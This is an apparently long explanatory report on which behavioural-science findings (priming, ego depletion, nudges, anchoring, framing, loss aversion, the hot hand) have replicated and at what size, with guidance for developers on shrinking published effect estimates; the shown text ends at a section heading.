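The evidence for goal priming still has problems. In the meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues, the preregistered studies had an average d of 0.02. Most of these were replications, often of the contested studies, so they are weaker evidence about goal priming. But if the true average were near 0.4, preregistering the studies should not have made almost all of it disappear.

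Another check, called z-curve, looks at how far the significant results in a set of studies clear the threshold for significance. If many only just clear it, the studies probably had little chance of success and researchers probably left many failures unpublished. The method estimates E, the share of all the tests run, published or not, that would come out significant. The largest possible share of false positives among the significant results is then:

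(1/E − 1) × (0.05/0.95)

A 2022 reanalysis of the earlier meta-analysis estimated E at 5.9%, barely above the 5% expected by chance alone. The formula then gives a maximum of 84% false positives among the significant findings. Replication Index later applied z-curve to the studies in the newer meta-analysis and estimated E at 25%, which lowers the maximum to 16%. But the confidence interval for E extended down to 10%, where the maximum is close to half. Schimmack also used ChatGPT to extract the test results from the articles, which could have introduced errors.

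Some of these priming effects are therefore probably real, but the literature doesn't show which. An independent, preregistered replication of a goal-related effect would support the defenders' case more than another meta-analysis of the old studies. For now, no social priming effect is reliable enough for a developer to build on, and a model trained on the published papers will have been trained on reports of many effects that do not exist.

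### Ego depletion

According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control tires with use, like a muscle. In a typical experiment, some participants first do a task that requires suppressing an impulse, such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, while others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

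Published studies of ego depletion found an average effect of d = 0.62. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, acknowledge that the effect fell close to zero when another team corrected for bias in small studies. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with a single computerised procedure and found an effect of d = 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. According to Discover magazine, Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, two of the theory's leading proponents, replied that the procedure was new and might not deplete self-control. Baumeister had recommended the task himself but said he had never been keen on it.

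Researchers responded to the objection by trying other procedures. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) used the colour-naming task in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people and found a small but significant effect of 0.10. The effect rose to 0.16 when the researchers excluded people who might have answered the second task at random. Vohs then led a test with Schmeichel and other colleagues, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), in which 36 laboratories each used one of two procedures, with 3,531 participants in all. The effect was 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under one that put the effect at around 0.30.

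A test led by one of the theory's own advocates is hard to dismiss as hostile, but Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, thought it left the question open. More recently, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, report effects of 0.31 to 0.35 from another collaboration between laboratories, with almost no variation among them. They attribute the difference from earlier results to how demanding the first task is.

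If they are right, ego depletion is real but requires a strong manipulation, and even then the effect is only about half the size reported in the older literature. After short laboratory tasks like those in the earlier projects, the effect size is at most about 0.1 to 0.2. A developer who wanted to discount ratings given late in a long session would do better to measure how the raters' consistency changes over time, since that would capture ordinary tiredness and boredom whether or not ego depletion exists.

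### Moral reminders, single victims and a fabricated dataset

Other famous failures concern honesty and generosity. In a 2008 study, people with an opportunity to cheat claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles if they had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments than if they had recalled books they had read. In a replication by 19 laboratories, the Ten Commandments group claimed 0.11 more. (FORRT lists both figures as values of d, but they are numbers of puzzles, a reminder to check crowdsourced lists against the original papers.)

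The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group described by statistics. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading figures about hunger in Africa. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the research with 1,004 participants and found no difference. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had found an average effect of r = 0.05, or about d = 0.10, so a small effect may exist in some settings.

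Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more truthful when they signed an honesty pledge at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. The paper combined two laboratory experiments with a field experiment at an insurance company, where customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles. Government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers and two others published five related experiments with 4,559 participants and a direct replication with 1,235. Signing first made no difference in any of the six.

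The following year, the blog Data Colada, run by the three researchers who conducted the 2011 Beatles experiment, presented evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' yearly mileage clusters around typical values, but in this dataset every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. The journal retracted the paper. Data Colada later also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments. The researchers under suspicion have denied fabricating data.

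Fabrication and failed replication are separate problems. Fabricated data are worthless as evidence, but the idea behind them could still be true, though in this case the replications counted against it. Nor is a failed replication a reason to suspect fraud. Diederik Stapel invented data for years, but most of the doubtful priming findings were probably flukes from small samples, as Scientific American reports. For someone building a system, a retraction for fabrication means removing that study and recalculating everything that relied on it, including any meta-analysis, while a failed replication is new evidence to combine with the old.

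### How well do nudges work?

A nudge steers people towards an option without forbidding the others or changing their cost. Examples include reminder letters, simpler forms, and telling people what their neighbours do. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022) and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. They also found signs of publication bias and estimated that the average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe.

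Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in the same journal with *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. No one knows exactly how journals and researchers selected the results, so the team fitted many models of the selection process and gave more weight to those that fit the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. The title goes further than the analysis, because an average near zero is compatible with some nudges working well and others not at all, and the effects in this collection varied a great deal. The corrected result was inconclusive for nudges that change how options are arranged, such as defaults.

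Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about the missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided these assumptions by collecting every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. They compared these 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, with trials from academic journals. The outcome was take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged.

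The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journals, a third more than in the comparison group, but by only 1.4 points, or 8%, in the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6 points or more, so estimates that reached significance were bound to be large. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges.

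The two critical papers agree more than their titles suggest. By a standard conversion, a rise in take-up from 17.5% to 18.9% is a d of about 0.05, almost the same as the corrected average of 0.04. But the 0.05 comes from a sample of 23 million people, which makes it clearly distinguishable from zero. An effect of that size may be well worth having from a letter that costs pennies. A simulated population that responds to every nudge with a d of 0.43, however, would overstate the typical effect roughly tenfold.

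### Why defaults may be different

Most nudges work only if people notice and act on them. A reminder to save for retirement has no effect on someone who throws it away. But a default applies to everyone who does nothing, including people who never knew they had a choice. People may also take the default as a recommendation, or come to see it as something they already have and would lose by switching.

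Defaults have large measured effects. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average d of 0.68, though with wide variation. Publication bias may have inflated that average, but some of the best evidence comes from company records. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among people hired after the change and 49% among those hired in the year before it.

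Even here, the lasting benefit can be much smaller than the initial effect. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed savers in nine such plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Many employees leave their jobs and withdraw the money.

The research on defaults is the relevant evidence for the consent rules that privacy lawyers defend, and the average effect of all nudges would be misleading. This research also matters for preference learning, because if half of a group accepts whatever option is preselected, the fact that people kept an option is weak evidence of what they want.

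The table sets the original results against the later ones. Sizes are Cohen's d unless it says otherwise.

| Effect | Original size | Later size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age words slow walking | 1.04 and 0.79 | No slowing with 120 people | Failed |
| Imagining a professor improves quiz scores | 13.2 percentage points | 0.14 points | Failed |
| Money reminders raise support for the social system | 0.80 | 0.01 | Failed |
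| Hostile sentences make a character seem hostile | 3 points out of 10 | 0.08 points | Failed |
| A US flag shifts people towards conservative views | 0.50 | 0.03 | Failed in a test with 6,082 people |
| Recalling the Ten Commandments reduces cheating | 1.45 fewer puzzles claimed | 0.11 more | Failed |
| Cleanliness softens moral judgement | 0.60 and 0.85 | 0.01 or less | Failed |
| Ego depletion | 0.62 (published average) | 0.04 to 0.10 in three projects, 0.31 to 0.35 in a fourth | Disputed |
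| People give more to one identified victim | $2.38 against $1.14 | No difference | Failed; may be very small |
| Signing first makes people more honest | About 10% more miles reported | No difference | Failed; original retracted |
| Nudges in general | 0.43, or 8.7 percentage points | 0.04 after correction, or 1.4 points | Much smaller; varies by type |
| Defaults | 0.68 (published average) | No comparable corrected figure | Probably real; size varies |

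## Effects that held up, and disputes over their size and meaning

Many of the biases on AI developers' lists have replicated much better than priming. Researchers have repeatedly found that people give higher estimates after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one, and that they choose differently when a description counts deaths instead of lives saved. But to build a system that corrects people's judgement, designers also need to know how large each effect is among their own users and whether it reflects a mistake. The evidence on both points is much less settled.

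### Twenty-eight effects in 36 countries

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved every procedure in advance. Each of the 125 groups of participants took about half of the tests, so each finding had roughly 7,000 participants.

When repeated, fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) were statistically significant in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from d = 0.60 to 0.15. With 7,000 people even a tiny effect is significant, so the fifteen successful replications vary widely in size. In one, people trusted others less to save water when a text called everyone "consumers" instead of "individuals", but the effect shrank from 0.87 to 0.12. Another was false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people would choose as you do. Its effect size was 1.18 in one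 scenario and 0.95 in another, both slightly larger than in the 1977 original.

Some claims about judgement failed to replicate. In one original experiment, about 40 students solved more logic puzzles when the text was hard to read, supposedly because the effort made them think harder. In the replication, which had 2,580 participants, the hard-to-read font made no difference (d = −0.03).

The project's main purpose was to measure how much effects vary from place to place. Almost all the effects that failed to replicate were close to zero everywhere. If differences in people or setting were the usual reason for failed replications, as researchers often suggest, these effects should have appeared in some groups and not in others. Eleven of the 28 effects, mostly the largest ones, varied more than chance would explain. Tau, the standard deviation of the true effect across settings, was above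 0.20 for only one effect and around 0.10 for eight others. With an average effect of 0.40 and a tau of 0.10, about 95% of settings would have a true effect between 0.20 and 0.60. Klein and colleagues also found little difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the rest.

This is good news for a developer who wants to use a well-replicated bias in a new country. But each test used one fixed set of materials, so the project shows how an effect varies across people but not across wordings and tasks. Researchers have since given these materials to language models too.

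### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. It replicated strongly in the first Many Labs project, which tested 13 effects on 6,344 participants and was reported in *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014). Participants estimated four quantities, including the distance from San Francisco to New York. Some first read that the distance was more than 1,500 miles, and others that it was less than 6,000. The effect was significant for all four questions in all 36 samples. It ranged from d = 1.17 for the distance to d = 2.42 for the number of babies born each day in the United States. At d = 1.17, a random person who saw the high number gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 80% of the time, and at d = 2.42 this rises to about 96%.

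The original study, from 1995, had an effect size of 0.93, but it used a different design and averaged 15 questions, so the comparison is rough. The effect also varied between samples, especially on the question about Chicago's population. Klein and colleagues suggest that some groups knew more about Chicago than others. If so, a system would need to know how much each user knows about a topic before it could judge how far an anchor had moved them. Attempts to measure how prone individual people are to anchoring have mostly produced unreliable scores, so a user's past behaviour may not help much.

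Not every number acts as an anchor. In a 2008 study, people expected a new phone to make 58% of its sales in the United States if it was named P97, but only 52% if it was named P17. *Many Labs 2* repeated the test with 6,826 people and found averages of 49.9% and 49.0%, an effect size of 0.04 compared with 0.30 in the original. The original researchers had worried that number keys on a computer might interfere, but the 11 sites that used pen and paper found no effect either. A developer who read only that "anchoring replicates" might build a system that discounts people's estimates whenever a number appears on the screen.

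Psychologists also disagree about why anchoring happens. According to one explanation, people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. If so, they should stay closer to the anchor when they have less time. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* tested this in four studies with 898 participants and found no effect, so giving users more time to think may not reduce anchoring. Anchoring itself disappeared in the two studies that departed from the usual way of asking.

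Whether anchoring is a mistake depends on the anchor. The statements about the distance to New York were true, so a person who doesn't know the distance should take them into account. The error, if there is one, is relying on them too heavily. Similarly, someone who raises their stated budget after seeing an apartment advertised at $3,000 a month may have been biased by the advertisement, or may have learned from it what apartments cost.

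### Gain and loss framing

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One version said that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version described the same programmes in terms of deaths. It said that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the programmes were described by lives saved, 72% of students chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% when they were described by deaths.

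Later researchers have found the same pattern many times, but its size varies several-fold. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the estimates below, and the other comes from the first Many Labs project.

| Evidence on framing | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1981) | h = 1.05 |
| Kühberger (1998), a meta-analysis | d = 0.31 |
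| Druckman (2001) | h = 0.97 |
| First Many Labs project (2014) | d = 0.60 |
| Steiger and Kühberger (2018) | d = 0.52 |

The letters matter because d and h are different scales. Cohen's h compares two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Cohen's h for the 1981 proportions, 0.72 and 0.22, is 1.05. Cohen's d compares averages, so researchers have to convert percentages to report it. From the same answers, the Many Labs team calculated d = 1.13. The difference is small compared with the variation in the table, but a program that treated h and d as interchangeable would still introduce an error.

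If half of all participants chose the certain outcome when both versions are combined, a d of 0.31 would mean that about 57% chose it in one version and 43% in the other. A d of 0.60 would mean about 63% and 37%. These gaps are about 14 and 27 percentage points, compared with the original gap of 50.

Differences between populations can't explain much of this. When the Many Labs team gave the disease problem to 36 samples, the results varied no more than chance would predict. The 1998 meta-analysis combined many kinds of framing task, so the materials probably matter more. One response in *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, a set of replies to the first Many Labs project, warned that repeating a study with a single story can hide how much the result depends on that story. A developer whose software describes pension options as gains or losses can't assume the effect will be the same size as in the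 disease problem.

A second problem from 1981 shows that changing the materials can easily change whether an effect replicates. People imagine buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and learn that a shop 20 minutes away sells one of them for $5 less. In the original study, 68% would make the trip to save $5 on a $15 item, but only 29% would for a $125 item. *Many Labs 2* updated the products and prices, and found 49% for the cheap item and 32% for the expensive one. The effect clearly replicated, but at less than half its original size. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025) kept the $5 saving, and only 11% would make the trip for the cheap item and 7% for the expensive one. That difference was not significant, so the study counts as a failed replication.

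The two replications' results are more similar than their verdicts suggest. The odds of making the trip were about twice as high for the cheap item as for the expensive one in *Many Labs 2*, and about 1.6 times as high in the 2025 study. Hardly anyone now travels 20 minutes to save $5, so the item's price can make little difference.

Researchers also dispute whether the disease problem reveals an error. The standard is that two descriptions of the same outcomes should lead to the same choice. But people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the two versions describe different outcomes. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the text included "exactly", but other researchers have found framing effects that persist despite such clarifications.

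### The conjunction fallacy, sunk costs and hindsight

The conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda problem, is judging a combination of two things more probable than one of them alone. In the simplest version of Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study, 85% of 142 students said that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found an error rate of 58% among people answering alone for no reward, 33% when a correct answer earned a small payment, and about 10% when people could also discuss the problem in groups of three. Tversky and Kahneman had also found that wording matters: the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked about a health survey in numbers of people instead of percentages.

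The fallacy is real, but no single rate describes it. A rater who works alone, quickly and for a flat fee may be much more prone to it than a careful one. Choosing the feminist bank teller is an error only if people understood the question as the researchers meant it. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by describing Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% still chose the feminist bank teller. Misreading explains some of the errors, but probably not most.

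Sunk costs are costs that nobody can recover. According to standard economics, they should not affect a person's decisions, because only future costs and benefits depend on the choice. The first Many Labs project asked people to imagine having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket said they were more likely to go than those who imagined getting it for free. The effect was small but close to the original, with an effect size of 0.27 compared with 0.23, although only half of the 36 samples were large enough to detect it on their own.

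In a related problem, people imagined going to the theatre and losing either a $10 note or a ticket they had already bought. In 1981, 88% of those who imagined losing the note said they would still buy a $10 ticket, compared with 46% of those who imagined losing the ticket. The 2025 replication found 90% and 77%. The difference was again significant, but it had shrunk from 42 percentage points to 13. Someone who goes to a game because the ticket was expensive might just dislike waste, and a system that advises them to stay at home gives that dislike no weight.

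Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned how it ended gave that ending a higher probability, even when he told them to answer as if they didn't know. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 890 people and found an average effect size (d) of 0.60. A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues had found 0.39 across 95 studies.

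Here too, part of the pattern may be reasonable, since the outcome of a war is evidence about which side was stronger. The error is clearer when people misremember their own predictions. Suppose an adviser recommended a sound investment that later lost money. A rater who lowers the score after learning of the loss may be learning something about the adviser or blaming the adviser for bad luck.

### Prospect theory

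Kahneman and Tversky brought several of these patterns together in prospect theory, published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Earlier economic theory usually assumed that people judge a risky choice by how wealthy it might leave them. In prospect theory, they judge it by gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. The value function turns a gain or loss of x dollars into a subjective value:

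v(x) = x^α if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is less than zero

The exponents α and β describe how quickly people become less sensitive as amounts grow. The loss aversion coefficient λ is how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain, so a value of 1 means no loss aversion. The 1992 paper estimated medians of 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ from the choices of 25 graduate students. Some training objectives for chatbots now use a version of this function.

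With those numbers, a gain of $100 has a value of about 57.5 and a gain of $50 about 31.3. A 50% chance of $100 is worth half of 57.5, or about 28.8, so the person prefers a certain $50. (This example leaves out the full theory's adjustment of the probabilities.) The preference reverses for losses, as it did in the disease problem. A certain loss of $50 has a value of −70.4, while a 50% chance of losing $100 has a value of −64.7, so the person gambles. Loss aversion shows up when a bet mixes gains with losses. A person with these values would accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome paid at least $251.

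The choice patterns behind prospect theory have replicated very well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave the original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced 94% of the results, though often in a weaker form, and 12 of the 13 contrasts that matter most for the theory. The 2025 study of classic problems also found that people were more cautious about gains, where 84% chose the safe option, than about losses, where 56% did. Even so, most people in that study chose the safe option for losses, whereas most people gamble in the theory's best-known examples.

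These replications support the general shape of the function more than its numbers. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. On average, people become less sensitive as amounts and probabilities grow, as the theory predicts. But the estimates depend systematically on the procedure. Two methods that should reveal the same preference give different numbers, so an exponent that a developer copies from a paper partly reflects the method used to estimate it.

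### How large is loss aversion, and who has it?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the largest collection of evidence, examined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, not far below the 1992 figure. The 95% interval, from 1.820 to 2.102, describes the uncertainty about that average and does not mean that most people, or most studies, fall within it.

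Other reviews found less loss aversion. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with two earlier meta-analyses. One, of 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands, estimated λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. The other, by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, estimated it at 1.31 from 17 studies of bets that mix gains with losses. If the exponents stay at 0.88, the gain a person needs before risking a $100 loss on a coin toss falls from $251 to $214 with a λ of 1.955, and to $136 with a λ of 1.31.

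Part of the disagreement is about how researchers measure λ. In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart reported that they could make loss aversion disappear or reverse by changing the range of gains and losses that people saw. Loss aversion was present when gains went up to $40 and losses only to $20, a common design, but absent when both had the same range. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that people in the different conditions had judged different bets, which could distort the comparison. Walasek and Stewart maintained in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* that the range affects which bets people accept, and concluded that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion. If they are right, averaging 607 such estimates gives a precise figure that still does not reliably measure loss aversion.

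Loss aversion also seems to depend on the amount at stake. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva and colleagues, 2020) argued that the effect is stronger in some people and situations than in others, but that claims it doesn't exist were exaggerated. FORRT lists one replication, by Zeif and Yechiam in 2022, with a mixed outcome. They got the same results with the original method, but found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies with 2,001 people, where they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order.

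Some critics doubt that loss aversion is a general principle. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) summarises the argument of the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker. People often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and they tend to stay with what they have. Textbooks treat both habits as evidence of loss aversion, but inertia could also produce them. Risky bets provide better evidence, though mostly when the stakes are substantial and turning down the bet is not the same as doing nothing.

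Loss aversion may also be less common outside universities. Three surveys of representative samples of Americans, with 3,000 participants and real money at stake, found that about half the population would accept bets that lose money on average. Experts had expected 70% to 90% of people to be loss averse. An AI system that corrected everyone for an average λ of about 2 would then move about half of its users in the wrong direction.

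Studies of workplace bonuses show the same gap between the laboratory and everyday life. Some employers pay a bonus in advance and take it back if the worker misses a target, hoping that the fear of losing it will increase effort. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* found that these contracts raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but only 0.02 in field experiments. It also found signs of publication bias.

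This evidence supports loss aversion as a common response to substantial risks, but it does not justify programming 2.25 into a system as a fact about people.

### When the standard is wrong: the hot hand

Even a precise estimate of an effect doesn't show that the people who display it are wrong. The clearest example is the hot hand, the belief among basketball players and fans that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had college players take about 100 shots each. The players scored about as often after three misses in a row as after three hits, so the researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. The belief became a standard example of people seeing patterns in randomness.

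Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the reasoning that almost everyone had missed for 30 years. Toss a fair coin three times, look only at the tosses that come straight after a head, and write down what share of them are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
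| TTT | None | Left out |
| TTH | None | Left out |
| THT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H and T | ½ |
| HHH | H and H | 1 |

The average of the six shares is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Pooling the eight tosses in the middle column gives four heads, exactly half. The bias arises because each sequence counts equally, however many tosses it contributes. HHH contributes two tosses that follow a head, both heads, but has the same weight as HTT, which contributes only one, a tail.

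The same thing happens with 100 shots. A player who always has a 50% chance of scoring will, on average, appear to score about 8 percentage points less often after three hits than after three misses. The players in the 1985 study scored about 3 points more often after three hits, which is a hot hand of about 11 points compared with what chance would produce.

The fans probably still overestimated the effect. In a survey for the 1985 paper, they guessed that a player who scores half the time would score 61% of the time after a hit and 42% after a miss, a gap of 19 percentage points after a single shot. But people who exaggerate a real effect need a different correction from people who see one that doesn't exist. Repeating the survey would never have revealed the researchers' error, which was in the standard they used to judge the fans. An AI system built in 2010 to correct belief in the hot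 hand would have relied on an apparently solid finding and made its users' predictions worse.

### Risk preferences without risk

Prospect theory is disputed in the same way. A system should respect people's caution if they really feel losses more strongly than gains, but if they are cautious because they misjudge the value of a bet, it could help by calculating that value for them.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes with money inside. One set had 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents, giving a 90% chance of $25. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the computer paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100. The mirror for this set always paid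 $22.50, so anyone who valued it at another amount was making a mistake.

The lotteries produced the patterns that prospect theory predicts. Data Colada gives the example of people paying more than $1 for a 1% chance of winning $100, and also more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Both attitudes reverse when the outcome is likely, so people undervalue a gain and gamble to avoid a loss. According to prospect theory, this is partly because people treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller.

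But the mirrors produced the same patterns at about the same strength, although they involved no probabilities. They even produced apparent loss aversion. In one task, half of the boxes contained a loss of $10 and the other half a gain that rose from one question to the next. When the gain was $18, the mirror paid a certain $4, so anyone who chose $0 instead was turning down $4. Fear of loss can't explain that choice, because no loss was possible. People who showed stronger patterns with mirrors also showed them with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour comes from the difficulty of working out what a bet is worth, and that policymakers should not treat it as a preference.

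Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions, and this group chose a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. The rest mostly valued the mirrors correctly. If the participants who made errors thought a mirror was another lottery, their answers would show ordinary attitudes to risk, and the similarity between the two versions would prove nothing.

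Oprea replied that some of the criticism attacked claims he had not made. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he also argued that excluding these participants changes less than his critics suggest, because they focused on the median, the middle answer. The remaining participants still erred in the direction of the classic patterns about three times as often as in the opposite direction. The median can be correct despite this imbalance. For example, if 60 of 100 people value a mirror correctly, 30 err in the classic direction and 10 err in the opposite direction, the median is exactly right.

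Excluding people who fail a comprehension check doesn't settle the question, because it removes not only those who misunderstood the payment but also many who find calculations hard, whom complexity is most likely to affect. Calculation errors alone don't easily explain why, in the representative surveys of Americans, loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability.

Oprea says he is not rejecting prospect theory as a description of what people do. He and his critics disagree about how to interpret that description. A system that only predicts choices can use prospect theory whoever is right, but a system that acts on people's behalf has to rely on one interpretation or the other.

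### What a correction has to get right

A client might tell an investment program that she would refuse a coin toss that pays her $200 for heads and costs her $100 for tails. The bet is worth $50 on average. The program has to determine whether her refusal is evidence of how much risk she wants to take.

First, the program needs evidence on whether people like her are usually loss averse when the stakes are about this size. If half of them are not, it can't attribute the refusal to loss aversion just because textbooks describe the bias.

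The program also needs an accurate estimate of how strong the effect is. With a λ of 2.25, the client would need a prize of $251 to risk losing $100, so loss aversion alone would explain why she refuses $200. With a λ of 1.31, she would need only $136, and her refusal would suggest another reason, such as rent due next week. A program that assumed the larger λ would attribute her refusal to loss aversion and miss the only sign that she can't afford to lose $100.

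Finally, the right recommendation depends on whether her loss aversion is a mistake. If she misjudged the bet, it may be right to recommend more risk than she asked for. If losing $100 would really hurt her more than winning $200 would please her, the same recommendation gives her a portfolio she doesn't want. Replicating the effect, however many times, can't show which interpretation is correct, because she refuses the bet in both.

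The program could ask again in a simpler way, by showing her that ten such bets would earn $500 on average, with about a 17% chance of losing money overall, and then asking whether she would accept all ten. If she changes her mind, that would suggest that the difficulty of the calculation influenced her first answer, although accepting ten bets is not quite the same choice as accepting one. If she still refuses, there is less reason to think she made a mistake.

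## How to turn a replication record into an estimate of size and uncertainty

A system that corrects for a bias needs an estimate of the bias's size, so labeling the bias true or false based on its replication record isn't much help. Suppose an experiment with 50 people per group reports an effect of d = 0.50, and a replication with 200 people per group finds 0.10. The second result isn't significant, so the finding is labeled false, and a system that relies on the label sets the effect to zero. If the replication had found 0.21, the result would have been significant, the finding would have been labeled true, and the same system might have used the original 0.50. But results of 0.10 and 0.21 from studies of this size could easily differ by chance.

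Even a sound finding can change labels this way. According to Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, a replication of the same size has a 50% chance of reaching significance again if the original result was only just significant and nothing inflated its estimate. Tyner and colleagues concluded in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". A developer can avoid overconfidence by replacing the label with an estimate and a range.

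### Shrink the published estimate

The original study's estimate is 0.50, and its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true effect, is 0.20. A significant result from a study this small is probably too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) puts the average exaggeration at 2.9 times the true effect when a study had only a 13% chance of a significant result. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin in which that chance was 6%. The exaggeration was almost tenfold, and 24% of the significant results pointed in the wrong direction. An AI system built on a result that points the wrong way would make its users' errors worse.

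Confidence intervals don't protect against this. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when a study has less than a 50% chance of significance, the intervals around significant results miss the true effect more often than they should.

The remedy is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing the study. That expectation is called a prior. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so that about 95% of effects lie between −0.40 and 0.40. With p for the prior's standard deviation and s for the standard error:

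shrunk estimate = published estimate × p² / (p² + s²)

Both p and s are 0.20, so the fraction is one half and the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The estimate from a larger study would shrink less. With 500 people per group, the standard error would be about 0.06 and the estimate would fall only to 0.45.

The shrunk estimate depends heavily on the prior. It would be 0.40 if p were 0.40, and 0.10 if p were 0.10. As a rough guide, the median effect in the SCORE replications was about d = 0.20, which suggests a p of around 0.30 and an estimate of 0.35, so a p of 0.20 is on the sceptical side. Pawel and Held avoid choosing p by taking the width of the prior from the study itself. Without variation between settings, their method multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/z², where z is the estimate divided by its standard error. Here z is 2.5 and the result is 0.42. The correction is mild partly because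 the method uses an inflated estimate to set how large effects usually are.

### Allow for differences between settings

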